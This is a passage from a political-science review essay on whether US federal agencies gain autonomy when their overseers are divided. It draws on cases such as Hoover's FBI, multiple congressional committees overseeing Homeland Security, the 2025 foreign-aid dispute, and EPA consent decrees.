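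Maass was not wholly detached from the dispute. A former Bureau official told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers about working with him on the project, and Harold Ickes, who had fought for the Bureau as Secretary of the Interior, wrote the book's foreword. The court's opinion and Roosevelt's letters still confirm the main events, and they also show the water users' role, which a story about two rival agencies can miss. Browning calls the affair a power struggle between the water users, who preferred the Corps as builder, and the Roosevelt administration.

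The land rule is an example of paralysis. It was law from 1944, and the Interior Department consistently upheld it under presidents of both parties. But the department could not get the large owners to sell, and they could not get a full contract for the water.

### Hoover between presidents and Congress

Hoover directed the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972. He had no fixed term, and any of the eight presidents he served could have dismissed him. He wanted to keep his post, to make the bureau the leading investigator of political subversion, and to keep outsiders away from its files.

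Hoover offered presidents political information. The Church Committee reported in 1976 that Roosevelt had asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent telegrams opposing his defence policy. It also found that agents had gathered political intelligence for Lyndon Johnson at the 1964 Democratic convention. Johnson exempted Hoover from compulsory retirement at 70 that same year.

Truman was warier of the bureau. When he ordered loyalty checks on federal employees in March 1947, he wanted the Civil Service Commission, which handled government hiring, to do most of the investigating. Within days Hoover appeared before the House Un-American Activities Committee, which Truman disliked, and praised its work in exposing communists. Congress then gave the FBI most of the money for investigations, and Truman gave way.

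Hoover also had friends among the legislators who controlled his budget. John Rooney, who chaired the House subcommittee that handled FBI appropriations for most of the 1950s and 1960s, rarely challenged his requests. The bureau also lent agents to the full Appropriations Committee to investigate spending elsewhere in the government, and the committee's dependence on them left it badly placed to look for waste in the FBI.

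By 1970 Hoover could block a president's plan. That year Richard Nixon approved a proposal by his aide Tom Charles Huston to use burglary and mail opening against domestic radicals. Hoover objected, the attorney general supported him, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover was probably more worried about being found out than about the law, since the bureau had used both methods before.

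The arrangement depended heavily on Hoover. Congress began to prepare for his departure while he was still in office, with a 1968 law that required the Senate's consent for every later director. Hoover died in May 1972, and in 1976, after the Church Committee's investigation, Congress limited future directors to a single ten-year term.

The loyalty programme is the best evidence here that divided overseers help an agency. Truman and Congress disagreed, and the bureau got a task that Truman had meant for somebody else. But Congress also got what it wanted. When the bureau wrote political reports for Roosevelt and Johnson, it was obeying a president, however improperly. COINTELPRO, the bureau's secret campaign against political groups, comes closest to a strict escape from control, but it depended on secrecy and could have happened under a single overseer who did not look. Most presidents and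 legislators of the period also agreed that communism was a serious threat, and that agreement may have protected Hoover more than their disputes did.

### What happens to enforcement when politicians change

Cases like these attract attention because they are unusual. Statistical studies cover years of an agency's routine work and measure whether it changes when its overseers change.

In one of the best-known studies, *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman tracked the outputs of seven agencies through the late Carter and early Reagan years and looked for shifts after events such as a new appointment or a budget cut. All seven responded. Appointments had the strongest effects, ahead of budgets, legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisations. This is good evidence that agencies do not ignore elected officials, but it is weaker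 evidence about how agencies behave when those officials are divided, because Reagan's party controlled the Senate that confirmed his early appointees.

Wood had earlier found an agency that was less responsive to its overseers. *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988) examined how vigorously the Environmental Protection Agency enforced air pollution law between 1977 and 1985. It used Box-Tiao models, which estimate how far a data series shifts after a dated event, after accounting for its usual fluctuations. Wood concludes that elected officials have limited influence over an agency with substantial resources and a zeal for using them, and that such an agency can even move in the direction opposite to what its superiors want.

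This may not be strict escape, because Reagan was not the agency's only overseer. The Democratic-controlled House held the agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, in contempt in December 1982 for withholding documents on Reagan's instructions, and she resigned three months later. Strong enforcement under a president who wanted less of it could reflect the staff's own convictions, pressure from the House, or both. We cannot tell which from enforcement figures alone, because the staff and the House wanted much the same thing, as the Corps and its committee had.

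Andrew Whitford's *The Pursuit of Political Control by Multiple Principals* (2005) examines environmental enforcement as a struggle in which one principal's attempt at control can prompt an attempt by another. The agency is then pulled back and forth, which fits the view that influence passes between overseers better than the view that staff gain freedom. Firms may still experience the result as paralysis if the agency changes direction often enough.

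Kim tested the gridlock model more directly, using enforcement by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects workplaces. Kim measured the gridlock interval for each Congress from 1969 to 2000 under several assumptions about who holds a veto, and compared it with enforcement records from the 1980s and 1990s. The statistical method jointly estimates the average level of enforcement and how widely individual decisions vary around it.

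Kim treats movement in the average number of citations per inspection as responsiveness to politicians and the spread around that average as a sign of autonomy. Suppose inspectors issue an average of three citations per inspection in each of two years. In the first year nearly every inspection produces between two and four, and in the second they range from none to six. Inspectors seem to have used their own judgement more in the second year.

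The average moved mainly with the direction of shifts in the elected institutions' preferences, while autonomous choices depended on how far apart those preferences were. Both results agree with the model. The effects also varied with the preferences of the agency's own officials, as Kim's simulation had suggested.

Of the research on federal enforcement discussed so far, this comes closest to measuring strict escape, and it suggests escape within limits. Its weak point is the use of the spread in inspectors' decisions to measure autonomy. Those decisions may also vary because factories differ, a regional office is short of staff, or some inspectors are careless. Carelessness is slack, and the gridlock model gives no reason to expect more of it when the House and the president disagree. The spread measures autonomy only if these other causes do not change along with the width of the interval.

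### Judges who change decisions without hearing a case

Courts can affect an agency's routine decisions too. Brandice Canes-Wrone's *Bureaucratic Decisions and the Composition of the Lower Courts* (2003) examines the Army Corps of Engineers' decisions from 1988 to 1996 on permits for developers to fill or drain wetlands. It compares those decisions with the ideology of the lower federal courts that would hear any challenge. The Corps was less likely to grant a permit where the judges were more liberal.

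Most permit decisions never reach a judge, so the courts' effect must come largely from officials who expect a lawsuit and want to win it. A study that counted only the decisions courts overturned would miss nearly all of this effect. Judges gain this influence at the expense of the president, Congress or the Corps's own officials, depending on what each would have decided. The result also fits the gridlock model, in which a court can take away discretion that an agency gained from deadlock between Congress and the president.

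### Choosing when to act

Rachel Potter argues, in a 2017 article and the 2019 book *Bending the Rules*, that agency officials time their rulemaking to protect their policies from hostile overseers. They speed up, or "fast-track", a rule when the president, Congress and the courts are friendly, and delay, or "slow-roll", it when they are not.

The gridlock example shows how an agency can gain by waiting. An agency that wants 60 has to settle for 45 while the president wants 40. If it expects the next president to want 70, it can hold the draft and issue 60 after the election. Waiting then brings the policy 15 points closer to what the agency wants, but the agency has to live with the old policy in the meantime, and its forecast of the election may be wrong.

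Delay of this kind is strict escape if the agency ends up with the policy it prefers. From outside, it looks much like paralysis. It can also look like incapacity, since Bednar found that agencies short of expertise and experience finish fewer of their rules. A change in speed points to strategy when the political climate has changed but the agency's staff and workload have not.

### Choosing the form of a decision

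Jennifer Nou's *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013) describes how agencies can make it harder for the White House to review their work. An agency may issue guidance or decide individual cases instead of writing a rule. It may split one rule into several smaller ones, or present its cost-benefit analysis in a form that takes reviewers a long time to check. It may also recruit other agencies as allies.

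Splitting a rule works because the White House pays most attention to expensive rules. Under President Clinton's order on regulatory review, an economic effect of $100 million a year makes a rule "significant". An agency with a rule that would cost $180 million could divide it into two that cost $90 million each. Reviewers may still examine the smaller rules, because they have other grounds for calling a rule significant and considerable discretion over what they review. Nou's work is mainly a theory of what agencies have reason to do, supported by examples, and it doesn't estimate how often they do it. When the tactics succeed, the agency gains freedom from the president, but if it relies on a congressional committee as an ally, it may lose some of that freedom to the committee.

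Napolio's *Executive Coalitions and Congress* measures alliances between agencies as a tactic for avoiding oversight, in this case by Congress. When two agencies issue a policy together, a bill to overturn it usually has to go to the committees that oversee each agency. A bill about the Department of Homeland Security alone might go to one committee in each chamber, but if the department acts jointly with the Department of Energy, the bill will probably go to two in each.

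Extra committees give an agency more room only if they want something different from what its own committees want. In an example that ignores the president and the full chambers, an agency wants a policy of 60 while its own committees want 35 and 45. Acting alone, it can go no higher than 45 without being overturned. If it acts with a partner agency whose committees want 40 and 65, it can set 60, because the committee at 65 will block any bill that lowers the policy. A partner whose committees want 38 and 42 would not help, because neither would block a bill lowering the policy to 45.

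Napolio studied dozens of agencies over seventeen years and found that they were most likely to form coalitions when doing so increased disagreement among the committees overseeing them or made it easier for each committee to leave oversight to another. This gives some support to both the gridlock and the free-riding views, and Napolio interprets it as deliberate insulation, which is strict escape. But the agencies could instead be working together for a more innocent reason, because agencies that answer to different committees usually know about different things, and some problems need both kinds of knowledge.

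One of Napolio's examples shows how hard it is to establish why agencies cooperate. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency and the Army Corps of Engineers jointly issued a rule defining which waters the Clean Water Act covers. The House sent a bill against the rule to four committees, the Senate sent a similar bill to two, and neither passed. But the Clean Water Act gives both agencies a role in protecting wetlands, so they had to cooperate whatever they thought of the committees.

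The extra committees did not protect the rule for long either. Opponents used the Congressional Review Act, which lets senators remove a resolution from a reluctant committee. Both chambers voted to cancel the rule, but President Obama vetoed the resolution in January 2016. The next president ordered the agencies to reconsider the rule, and they repealed it in 2019. Disagreement between Congress and Obama had protected the rule while he was in office, much as the basic gridlock model predicts.

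### Vetoes that never happen

*Essays on Presidential and Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch* (Rezaee 2016) explains why how often the White House blocks an agency can be a misleading measure of the president's control.

In Rezaee's model an agency first decides whether to start a project, which costs it something. The president can then veto it, ignore it or help, and the agency chooses its effort, e, between 0 and 1. The president's help multiplies that effort, adding m units for each unit the agency puts in. Unless the president vetoes the project, the agency receives this much, less the cost of starting:

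e + me − e²/2

Each extra unit of effort up to the maximum is worth at least what it costs, so the agency sets e at 1. A president who shares the agency's aims then gains:

1 + m − m²/2

This is greatest when m is 1. Help from a friendly president doubles the project's success from 1 to 2 and raises the president's payoff from 1 to 1.5, so such a president will help if the effort takes less than 0.5 off that payoff. A president with the opposite aims loses 1 if the project goes ahead, and will veto it if vetoing means losing less than 1 in total. The agency anticipates this and never starts a project that the president would veto, so the record contains no vetoes even though the president has complete control.

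An obedient agency and an unsupervised one can therefore look alike in such data. Neither provokes a veto, because the obedient agency avoids giving cause for one and nobody is watching the unsupervised agency.

Rezaee tested the model on the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews rules. Presidents Clinton and Obama were disproportionately likely to review the policies of more liberal agencies, and President George W. Bush those of more conservative ones. If the office were mainly a watchdog, it should instead concentrate on agencies that disagree with the president. Rezaee takes this as evidence that presidents use review to strengthen projects they favour. It could also mean that friendly agencies attempt more, and that the White House wants to catch mistakes for which voters would blame the president. Under either explanation, a review is poor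 evidence of a struggle for control.

In another study, Rezaee, Abby Wood and Sean Gailmard examined congressional hearings. Committees held more hearings when an agency was making more policy and when the committee and the agency were further apart in ideology. When different parties controlled the House and Senate, hearings also increased with the disagreement between the two chambers' committees. This last result supports the view that rival overseers have more reason to monitor an agency, but more hearings don't necessarily mean that agencies changed their conduct.

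Surveying officials about whom they follow avoids some of these problems. In *The Diversity of Delegation and Consequences for Bureaucratic Responsiveness*, Selin (2013) used federal executives' own accounts of how responsive their agencies were to the president and to Congress. The more policy areas an agency covered, the more it favoured the president over Congress. The pattern held among both political appointees and senior career officials, and within agencies as well as between them.

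Selin's explanation is that an agency with many tasks must neglect some, and only the president can give it one list of priorities. The president's budget office sees requests for money, most major rules and most testimony before they go to Congress, whereas legislators tend to know only the programmes their own committees handle. Homeland Security officials testified before Congress 464 times in 2007 and 2008, on subjects from nuclear terrorism to fisheries. Such an agency does not necessarily do as it likes, because Selin's evidence suggests that much of the influence Congress loses goes to the president. A later survey of agencies with many committees found a similar pattern. The survey answers are perceptions, however, and officials may have reasons to describe themselves as loyal to the current president.

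### Three conflicting orders about foreign aid

During the 2025 dispute over foreign aid, agency officials were subject to a presidential order, a contrary statute and a court order at the same time. Congress had appropriated money for the U.S. Agency for International Development and the State Department to spend abroad. On 20 January, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid, and officials stopped paying contractors and charities, often for work those groups had already done.

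The president had a weaker legal claim to withhold money than Truman had in 1946. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974, after Nixon refused to spend large sums. The act lets a president ask Congress to cancel funds, but requires the government to release them if Congress does not agree within 45 days.

Several aid groups sued. On 13 February a federal judge, Amir Ali, temporarily barred officials from enforcing the blanket freeze. When the money still did not arrive, he ordered the government to pay nearly $2 billion for work completed before that date. On 5 March the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift the order.

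The remaining dispute was about money the agencies had not yet committed. In August an appeals court ruled that the aid groups had no right to sue over it. At the end of that month Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid and related spending. The 45 days would run past 30 September, when authority to spend much of the money would lapse, so Congress could defeat the request only by acting before then. Ali ordered the government to commit the funds before the deadline. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended his order for about $4 billion of the money. The majority thought the 1974 act, which Congress had written to restrain presidents, probably prevented private groups from bringing such a suit.

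The aid groups won payment for past work, but the president prevailed on the $4 billion. Influence passed from Congress to the president, partly because the sitting Congress did little to resist. Republicans controlled both chambers, and in July they had voted to cancel about $8 billion of other foreign aid at Trump's request. Neither a statute nor a sympathetic judge protected the agency's own staff. The administration had dismissed most of them by the summer, and on 1 July the State Department took over their remaining work.

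## Whether many congressional committees free the agency or strengthen the president

The agencies in Napolio's study came under additional committees by working with a partner. Most agencies have several committees even without a partner, because the divisions between committees often don't match those between departments. If the committees interfere with one another, the agency's staff might gain freedom, or the president might gain influence that Congress loses.

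### How one agency comes to answer to many committees

Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) point out in *Influencing the Bureaucracy* that at least four committees oversee every federal agency. Each chamber has an authorizing committee, which writes the laws that set the agency's powers, and an appropriations committee, which decides its funding. Other committees are involved when the agency's work overlaps with their subjects. A programme to inspect cargo at ports, for example, could involve the committees on trade, transport and terrorism.

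Each chamber of Congress sets its committees' jurisdictions in its own rules, and neither the president nor the other chamber has a say. Legislators have good reason to keep their committees' existing jurisdictions, because a seat on the right committee lets them take public positions on an issue, help constituents and claim credit at the next election.

Congress has struggled to work out which of its committees oversee which agencies. In 1993 a joint committee on congressional reform tried to find out by surveying career staff in the agencies' legislative offices by telephone, checking which committees had called officials to testify, and tracing bills that had gone to more than one committee. It considered matching committees to departments but decided against it, and concluded that the executive branch should be reorganised first.

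### The Department of Homeland Security

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies and programmes into the Department of Homeland Security, but many stayed under their old congressional committees. The Coast Guard, for example, which had been part of the Transportation Department since 1967, moved to the new department in 2003. According to the Atlantic Council's *Future of DHS Project* (2020), the House's transportation committee and the Senate's commerce committee still had primary jurisdiction over it.

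The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that leaders of the Department of Homeland Security appeared before 88 congressional committees and subcommittees. One expert told the commission that this was perhaps the largest single obstacle to the department's development. The commission wanted each chamber to have one appropriations subcommittee for homeland security and one permanent authorizing committee with nonpartisan staff.

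Congress adopted part of this. The House made its temporary homeland security committee permanent in 2005, according to EBSCO, and the Senate added homeland security to the work of its Governmental Affairs Committee. But neither chamber gave its committee exclusive jurisdiction, and in 2020 the Atlantic Council still listed eleven House committees and nine Senate committees with some authority over the department.

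With subcommittees included, the total is much higher. Clinton and colleagues cite a 2010 news report that put it at 108, and the Atlantic Council put it at more than 90 in 2020. The Daily Signal gives a range of 80 to 120 over the department's first fifteen years. These totals depend on the definition of oversight used, so the apparent fall from 108 may not be real.

In November 2020, six former secretaries and acting secretaries of homeland security from three administrations asked congressional leaders to consolidate oversight of the department. The chair of the House homeland security committee and two of his predecessors supported the idea. Oversight was still divided in 2026. The heads of three immigration agencies testified before the homeland security committee that February (Associated Press, *The Latest*, 2026), and Secretary Kristi Noem faced an oversight hearing before the House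 Judiciary Committee about three weeks later (Associated Press, *Noem defends Homeland Security Department in post-shooting appearances before Congress*, 2026).

Recent proposals focus on other changes. The House Intelligence Committee's *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report* (2026) lists twenty key recommendations, including closer relations between the legislators who authorize intelligence work and those who fund it, but not a single homeland security committee. Representative Delia Ramirez would instead split the Department of Homeland Security into standalone agencies, a plan DiMolfetta (2026) describes in *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation*. Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of the department, also wants to rethink it and calls it flawed from the start in *Homeland Security 25 Years Later* (2026). Splitting it up could bring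 the agencies closer to the committees' existing boundaries without any committee giving up power.

### What federal executives reported

Clinton and colleagues tried to survey every appointed and career executive who administered or managed a federal programme in 2007 and 2008. They approached 6,690 executives, and 2,225 of them (33 per cent), from 128 agencies and bureaus, answered at least some questions. Democrats controlled both chambers of the 110th Congress at the time, and President George W. Bush, a Republican, was in his second term.

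The executives rated how much influence congressional committees, the White House and other groups had over policy decisions in their agency. For each executive, the researchers subtracted the committees' rating from the White House's. A result of +4 meant that the White House had a great deal of influence and the committees had none, and −4 meant the reverse.

The executives also estimated how many committees actively oversaw their agency, choosing from 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, and 9 or more. The most common answer was 3–4. The average at Homeland Security was close to 7–8, among the highest of any agency. That average is far below 108 because the question left out subcommittees and each executive probably dealt with only some of the committees.

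The White House had more influence relative to Congress where more committees were active. In comparisons between agencies, each step up in the number of committees, such as from 1–2 to 3–4, was associated with an increase of 0.22 in the White House's relative influence, nearly a third of a standard deviation. The difference between no committees and nine or more was 1.1. That is about the gap between an agency where both branches have "a good bit" of influence and one where the president has "a good bit" but Congress has only "some".

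Among individual executives, each step added only 0.07 to 0.09, about a tenth of a standard deviation. The pattern held when the researchers compared executives in the same agency, so nothing those executives share, such as the agency's statute or reputation, can explain it. The smaller effect suggests that some of the difference between agencies has another cause. It could also reflect errors in individual executives' estimates, which partly cancel out in an agency's average.

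The researchers counted a result as statistically significant at the 10 per cent level, which means that if the number of committees made no difference, chance alone would produce a "significant" result about one time in ten. Many studies use a stricter 5 per cent level. The estimate of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.11, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.44.

### Testing other explanations

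An agency with many tasks might attract more committees and also be harder for Congress to follow. Clinton and colleagues therefore controlled for the number of policy areas each agency covered, which had little effect of its own. This result is hard to reconcile with Selin's other study, which also found that some agencies lean towards the president but attributed this to the number of policy areas.

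The main result held after the researchers allowed for whether an agency handled Bush's priorities, which might have attracted both White House attention and more committees. Executives at agencies that handled those priorities did report more committees. The result also held after the researchers allowed for the agency's ideology, its legal form and the share of its executives who worked outside Washington. When they left out political appointees, the estimate rose slightly, to 0.25.

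Committees might also have become active because the president was already gaining influence. Clinton and colleagues think this unlikely, because chamber rules fix jurisdictions in the short term and executives who saw growing White House involvement did not report more committees. The first reason is weaker, because the rules determine which committees may oversee an agency, while the survey measured which ones actually did, and that can change quickly.

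The reason more committees would weaken Congress is less clear. They may disagree, as in the gridlock model, or they may find it hard to coordinate and leave the work to one another, as in Gailmard's model. For 30 agencies, the researchers could compare the views of career executives with those of the committees the executives named. In 25 of these agencies, at least one committee was more liberal than the agency and at least one was more conservative, so a move in either direction would have displeased at least one committee.

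The number of committees predicted the president's relative influence, but the spread of their views did not. This suggests that coordination costs and free-riding explain the pattern, but the evidence is weak because nearly all of the 30 agencies had many committees and those committees were also divided.

The majority party does not seem to have made up for the divisions among its committees, at least in those two years, even though the Speaker of the House can coordinate them by choosing a lead committee for a bill and setting deadlines for the others. The pattern was much the same when the researchers compared the White House with "Democrats in Congress" instead of with committees.

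### Who gains what Congress loses

The survey's scale compares the influence of Congress with that of the White House and leaves out the agency's own officials. Suppose executives at an agency with few committees rate both the White House and the committees at 3 out of 4, while executives at an agency with many committees rate the White House at 3 and the committees at 2. The first agency scores 0 and the second +1, although the White House is equally influential at both. The influence Congress lost could have gone to the career staff, to an industry or to nobody.

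The study is therefore evidence that Congress loses influence to the president. It is not evidence that agencies escape control, because it does not measure how far officials could follow their own judgement.

The ratings also measure only perceptions, and they come from a single Congress that opposed the president. Legislators might work together differently under a president of their own party. Perceptions still matter, because an agency executive who thinks the White House has more influence will probably pay more attention to it.

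The Department of Homeland Security may soon provide another test. Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate the department aggressively in the Congress that begins in January 2027, on subjects ranging from the rapid growth of Immigration and Customs Enforcement to staff cuts at the department's cybersecurity agency. More hearings alone will not show that Congress has regained influence, because the executives who reported more active committees in 2007 and 2008 also tended to report less congressional influence relative to the president's.

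### Agencies that choose among their overseers

Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that intelligence agencies benefit from having several overseers. Gibson thinks they "forum shop", a term lawyers use for choosing the court most likely to rule in one's favour. An agency that dislikes one overseer's answer can try another, and each overseer may assume that someone else is watching.

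Paul Rosenzweig, a former deputy assistant secretary at Homeland Security, told Gibson that split oversight had given the department more independence. "A person with twelve bosses really has none," he said, adding that officials could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. He also called the oversight repetitive and said preparing for it took an immense amount of time.

Rosenzweig's account is direct evidence that the department escaped congressional control, but it is one former official's recollection, and he identifies no policy that the department obtained this way. The former secretaries who asked for fewer committees evidently did not think the independence was worth the trouble. They had left office, though, and an agency's leaders may want consolidation even if some of their staff benefit from the confusion.

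Gibson's other examples often involve a president. In 2013 Gibson called the Iran-Contra affair arguably the best case of an agent playing one principal against another. Congress had tried to end American aid to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but officials including the national security adviser and the director of central intelligence arranged to keep the money coming. They defied Congress to pursue a goal set by President Reagan, who had told his advisers to keep the contras alive "body and soul".

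President Obama chose among his own agencies' lawyers when he wanted legal support for military intervention in Libya in 2011. Lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments gave unfavourable advice, so he relied on the State Department's legal adviser, who took a broader view of presidential power.

Gibson's evidence on surveillance fits free-riding better than forum shopping. Judges on the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance complained that officials had misrepresented the National Security Agency's programmes. The Justice Department's ethics office never investigated. Gibson suggests that the office may have trusted other overseers to investigate, but it may have had other reasons.

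Gibson notes that recent intelligence scandals all happened under several overseers. This does not show that having several overseers caused the scandals, because every federal agency has several, including those that never have a scandal. Gibson also describes weaknesses that would hamper even a single committee. The Senate intelligence committee had about 15 per cent fewer staff than in 1977, and a former chairman said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term.

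### What overlapping committees can still do

Other scholars expect more committees to strengthen Congress. According to Clinton and colleagues, Aberbach held that committees can add to one another's influence if they examine different aspects of an agency's work, have their own sources of information or coordinate. David King and Anne Joseph O'Connell draw on the redundancy argument that a second committee may catch misconduct the first one missed. Several committees acting separately, through investigations, budgets and confirmations, might also put more pressure on an agency than it can resist.

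The survey of executives is evidence against the claim that more committees give Congress more influence over policy than the president has. It had no questions about whether more committees uncover more misconduct. More committees may also help individual legislators obtain grants, visas or disaster relief for their constituents, even as Congress as a whole loses influence over policy. If so, few members have much reason to support consolidating committees.

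Consolidation may also achieve less than its supporters expect. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to oversee Homeland Security as it oversees the Defense Department, through one main authorizing committee in each chamber. Yet executives in the more political parts of the Defense Department, such as the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported an average of seven to eight active committees in the survey, about as many as Homeland Security executives did. A single committee could shield an agency it favoured, as in Ferejohn and Shipan's model.

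As an interim step, the Atlantic Council suggests that the committees share some members, and that the chairs of other committees sit on the main homeland security committee. It also wants the department to share its reports to any one committee with all of them. These changes would make coordination easier while still letting a second committee investigate what the first ignored.

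## Agencies that use lawsuits and consent decrees to bind elected officials

An agency's leaders can protect a policy from their successors by settling a lawsuit with a group that wants the same policy. The settlement can take the form of a consent decree, which a court enters as its own order and can enforce. Officials who later take over the agency have to persuade the judge, or the group that sued, before they can change the policy. A decree can last for decades, whereas a friendly congressional committee can protect a policy only while its members keep their seats.

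### From a missed deadline to a court order

Congress often tells an agency to issue a rule by a certain date and lets private citizens sue if the agency misses the deadline. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied these "deadline suits" in *Environmental Litigation* (2014). Seven major environmental laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, allow such suits against the Environmental Protection Agency.

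Suppose a statute told the EPA to revise its soot limit by January, and by June it still hasn't. An environmental group sues. The agency has almost no defence because it missed the deadline, so the main question is how much more time it should get. The Justice Department, which represents the EPA in court, negotiates with the group. Officials told GAO that they consider the cost of litigation, the chance of winning and whether they can negotiate a settlement. The two sides agree on a new deadline eighteen months away, and the judge makes the agreement a court order.

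If the agency's staff already wanted a stricter limit, the order strengthens their position within the government. The White House review office can usually delay a draft rule, but the agency can now reply that a court has set a deadline. A new agency head who wants to drop the rule must ask the court for permission, and the judge can hold in contempt any official who ignores the order.

This deadline settlement sets when the EPA must decide but leaves open what it will decide. A substantive settlement would also commit the agency to a policy, such as a limit of 8 micrograms. That is more serious because an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, and the comments can't change much if the agency has already promised the result.

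An agency can also settle without a decree by signing a private contract with the group that sued. If the agency breaks the contract, the group's usual remedy is to revive the lawsuit. Kranz (2026) explains in *A Department Untethered* that judges in most cases have no role in approving these contracts. Judges must review a consent decree before entering it, but can then enforce it directly.

A decree that fixes policy can protect an agency from a president's orders, which gridlock in Congress cannot do. Suppose an agency has signed a decree that sets policy at 60 on the earlier scale of regulatory strictness. A new president wants 40, the House wants 30 and the Senate wants 62. The Senate would block any statute that lowered the policy, but without the decree the president could order the agency to set it at 40. The decree therefore keeps the policy 20 points higher. It gives much less protection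 against a new statute. If the Senate wanted 45, all three could agree on a lower number, and the court would generally have to adapt the decree to the new law.

### The argument that decrees displace elections

In 1976 the EPA settled a lawsuit by accepting a consent decree that required it to write rules for 65 toxic water pollutants. Companies objected that the decree took away the agency's discretion. A federal appeals court upheld the decree in 1983, partly because it left the content of the rules to the EPA. Judge Malcolm Wilkey dissented, writing that government by consent decree "degrades the institutions of representative democracy" and gives interest groups more power (quoted in Grossman 2012, *Use and Abuse of Consent Decrees in Federal Rulemaking*).

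The law professor Michael McConnell developed this objection in *Why Hold Elections?* (1987). Voters replace an administration partly to change its policies, but a departing administration can settle a lawsuit on terms that its successor must obey. McConnell called this "a new species of lawmaking", a phrase Grossman later repeated to Congress. Rabkin and Devins argued in *Averting Government by Consent Decree* (1987) that the Constitution limits how far courts can enforce settlements with the federal government.

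Officials have a motive to sign such agreements. Grossman cites Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, who pointed out that officials can use decrees to gain an advantage over their successors and other branches of government. The Heritage Foundation's *Regulation Through Sham Litigation* adds that decrees let politicians disclaim responsibility for unpopular decisions. Decrees also weaken the president's budget office and reduce Congress's influence through oversight and funding.

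Governments sell thirty-year bonds and sign long leases, and a regulation stays in force until somebody repeals it, so the objection to consent decrees cannot simply be that they bind the next government. But a new administration can begin repealing a regulation on its own authority, while a decree gives a judge and a private group a say in whether it may begin. The objection is therefore much stronger against decrees that fix policy than against those that set a date for a decision Congress had already required.

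### Limits on what a decree can contain

In March 1986 Attorney General Edwin Meese told the government's lawyers to stop signing most of these agreements. Under his memorandum, they should not ordinarily accept a decree that turns an agency's discretion over its regulations into a duty, limits its future leaders' freedom to respond to new circumstances, or commits it to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. Senior officials can approve exceptions.

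Meese thought that the Constitution forbade many such promises. In a 1999 legal opinion, under President Clinton, the Department of Justice disagreed, concluding that an administration can generally commit itself on how it will use discretion that Congress has given it. But a settlement cannot excuse an agency from statutory requirements, such as taking public comments on a rule, and the president cannot sign away powers that come directly from the Constitution. The department also considered shorter commitments less likely to be unlawful.

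The Supreme Court set out what a decree may contain in *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). Black and Hispanic firefighters had sued Cleveland over discrimination in promotions, and the city agreed to promote more of them. The firefighters' union objected. The Court held that a decree can give the plaintiffs more than a judge could have ordered after a trial. But the decree must resolve a dispute the court has power to hear, stay within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law the suit relies on. The parties also can't agree to do something a statute forbids.

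The union had joined the case as an intervenor, an outsider whom the judge allows to take part. The Court held that an intervenor may object and present evidence but cannot block a decree by refusing to consent. According to Just Security's legal commentary *Trump's Use of Consent Decrees to Dismantle Policy*, the intervenor's consent is necessary only if the decree would impose duties on it or dispose of its valid claims. A power company therefore has little protection against a deadline settlement, because the deadline binds only the EPA. The company usually has to wait for the rule and then challenge it.

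Officials who inherit a decree can ask the court to change it. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), they must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that their proposed revision suits the change. A new administration's disagreement with the decree may not be enough. In *Frew v. Hawkins* (2004), the Supreme Court enforced a decree against Texas officials but warned that decrees can "improperly deprive future officials of their designated legislative and executive powers". In 2009, it told judges to be more flexible about decrees that govern state institutions.

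A consent decree can outlast the officials who signed it by decades. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Shakman v. Pritzker* describes a 2022 ruling that the governor of Illinois had satisfied a decree about fifty years old. That decree restricted political hiring, and its long duration was useful because incoming officials might well have wanted to resume the practice.

### Testing the charge against the EPA

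Critics use "sue and settle" for cases in which an agency invites or welcomes a lawsuit from its allies so that the settlement will require what the agency already wanted to do. Stephen Johnson's *Sue and Settle* recounts that the complaint used to come from environmental groups and academics, who objected in the late twentieth century that companies were suing over new rules and then privately negotiating weaker ones.

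The best-known count is from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Its 2013 report listed 71 lawsuits from 2009 to 2012 that ended in settlements requiring action by the EPA or another federal agency. The Chamber said these had led to more than 100 new rules. The count shows how often agencies settled and what followed, but not whether they wanted to be sued. Kranz also faults the Chamber for not separating agreements to decide by a certain date from agreements to adopt a certain policy.

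GAO reviewed the 32 major rules that the EPA said it had issued between May 2008 and June 2013 and found that nine followed settlements in deadline suits. There were seven such settlements, all under the Clean Air Act. None of them fixed the final content of a rule, and some allowed the EPA to decide that no rule was necessary. The settlements affected priorities mainly in the EPA office that handles air quality standards.

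The two counts are compatible because the Chamber included minor rules and other agencies, but they support different conclusions about control. The Chamber's list suggests that settlements prompted much regulation, while GAO's finding suggests that they seldom determined what the major rules required. In written answers to a Senate committee, William Kovacs, a Chamber official, rejected GAO's conclusion that the effect was limited (*Examining the Federal Regulatory System to Improve Accountability, Transparency and Integrity*, 2015). Nine of 32 is more than a quarter, which matters to the companies that had to comply. But those rules might have appeared anyway, perhaps later, because the statutes required the agency to act.

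In a 2014 study for the *Virginia Law Review*, Ben Tyson sorted environmental settlements by whether the government had promised only to make a decision through the normal process or had also promised what the decision would be. According to Kranz, Tyson found that industry sought promises about the outcome far more often than environmental groups did. This is evidence against the usual charge of collusion, that environmental groups write the rules. It does not rule out collusion over deadlines, since an agency may welcome a date it can show the White House.

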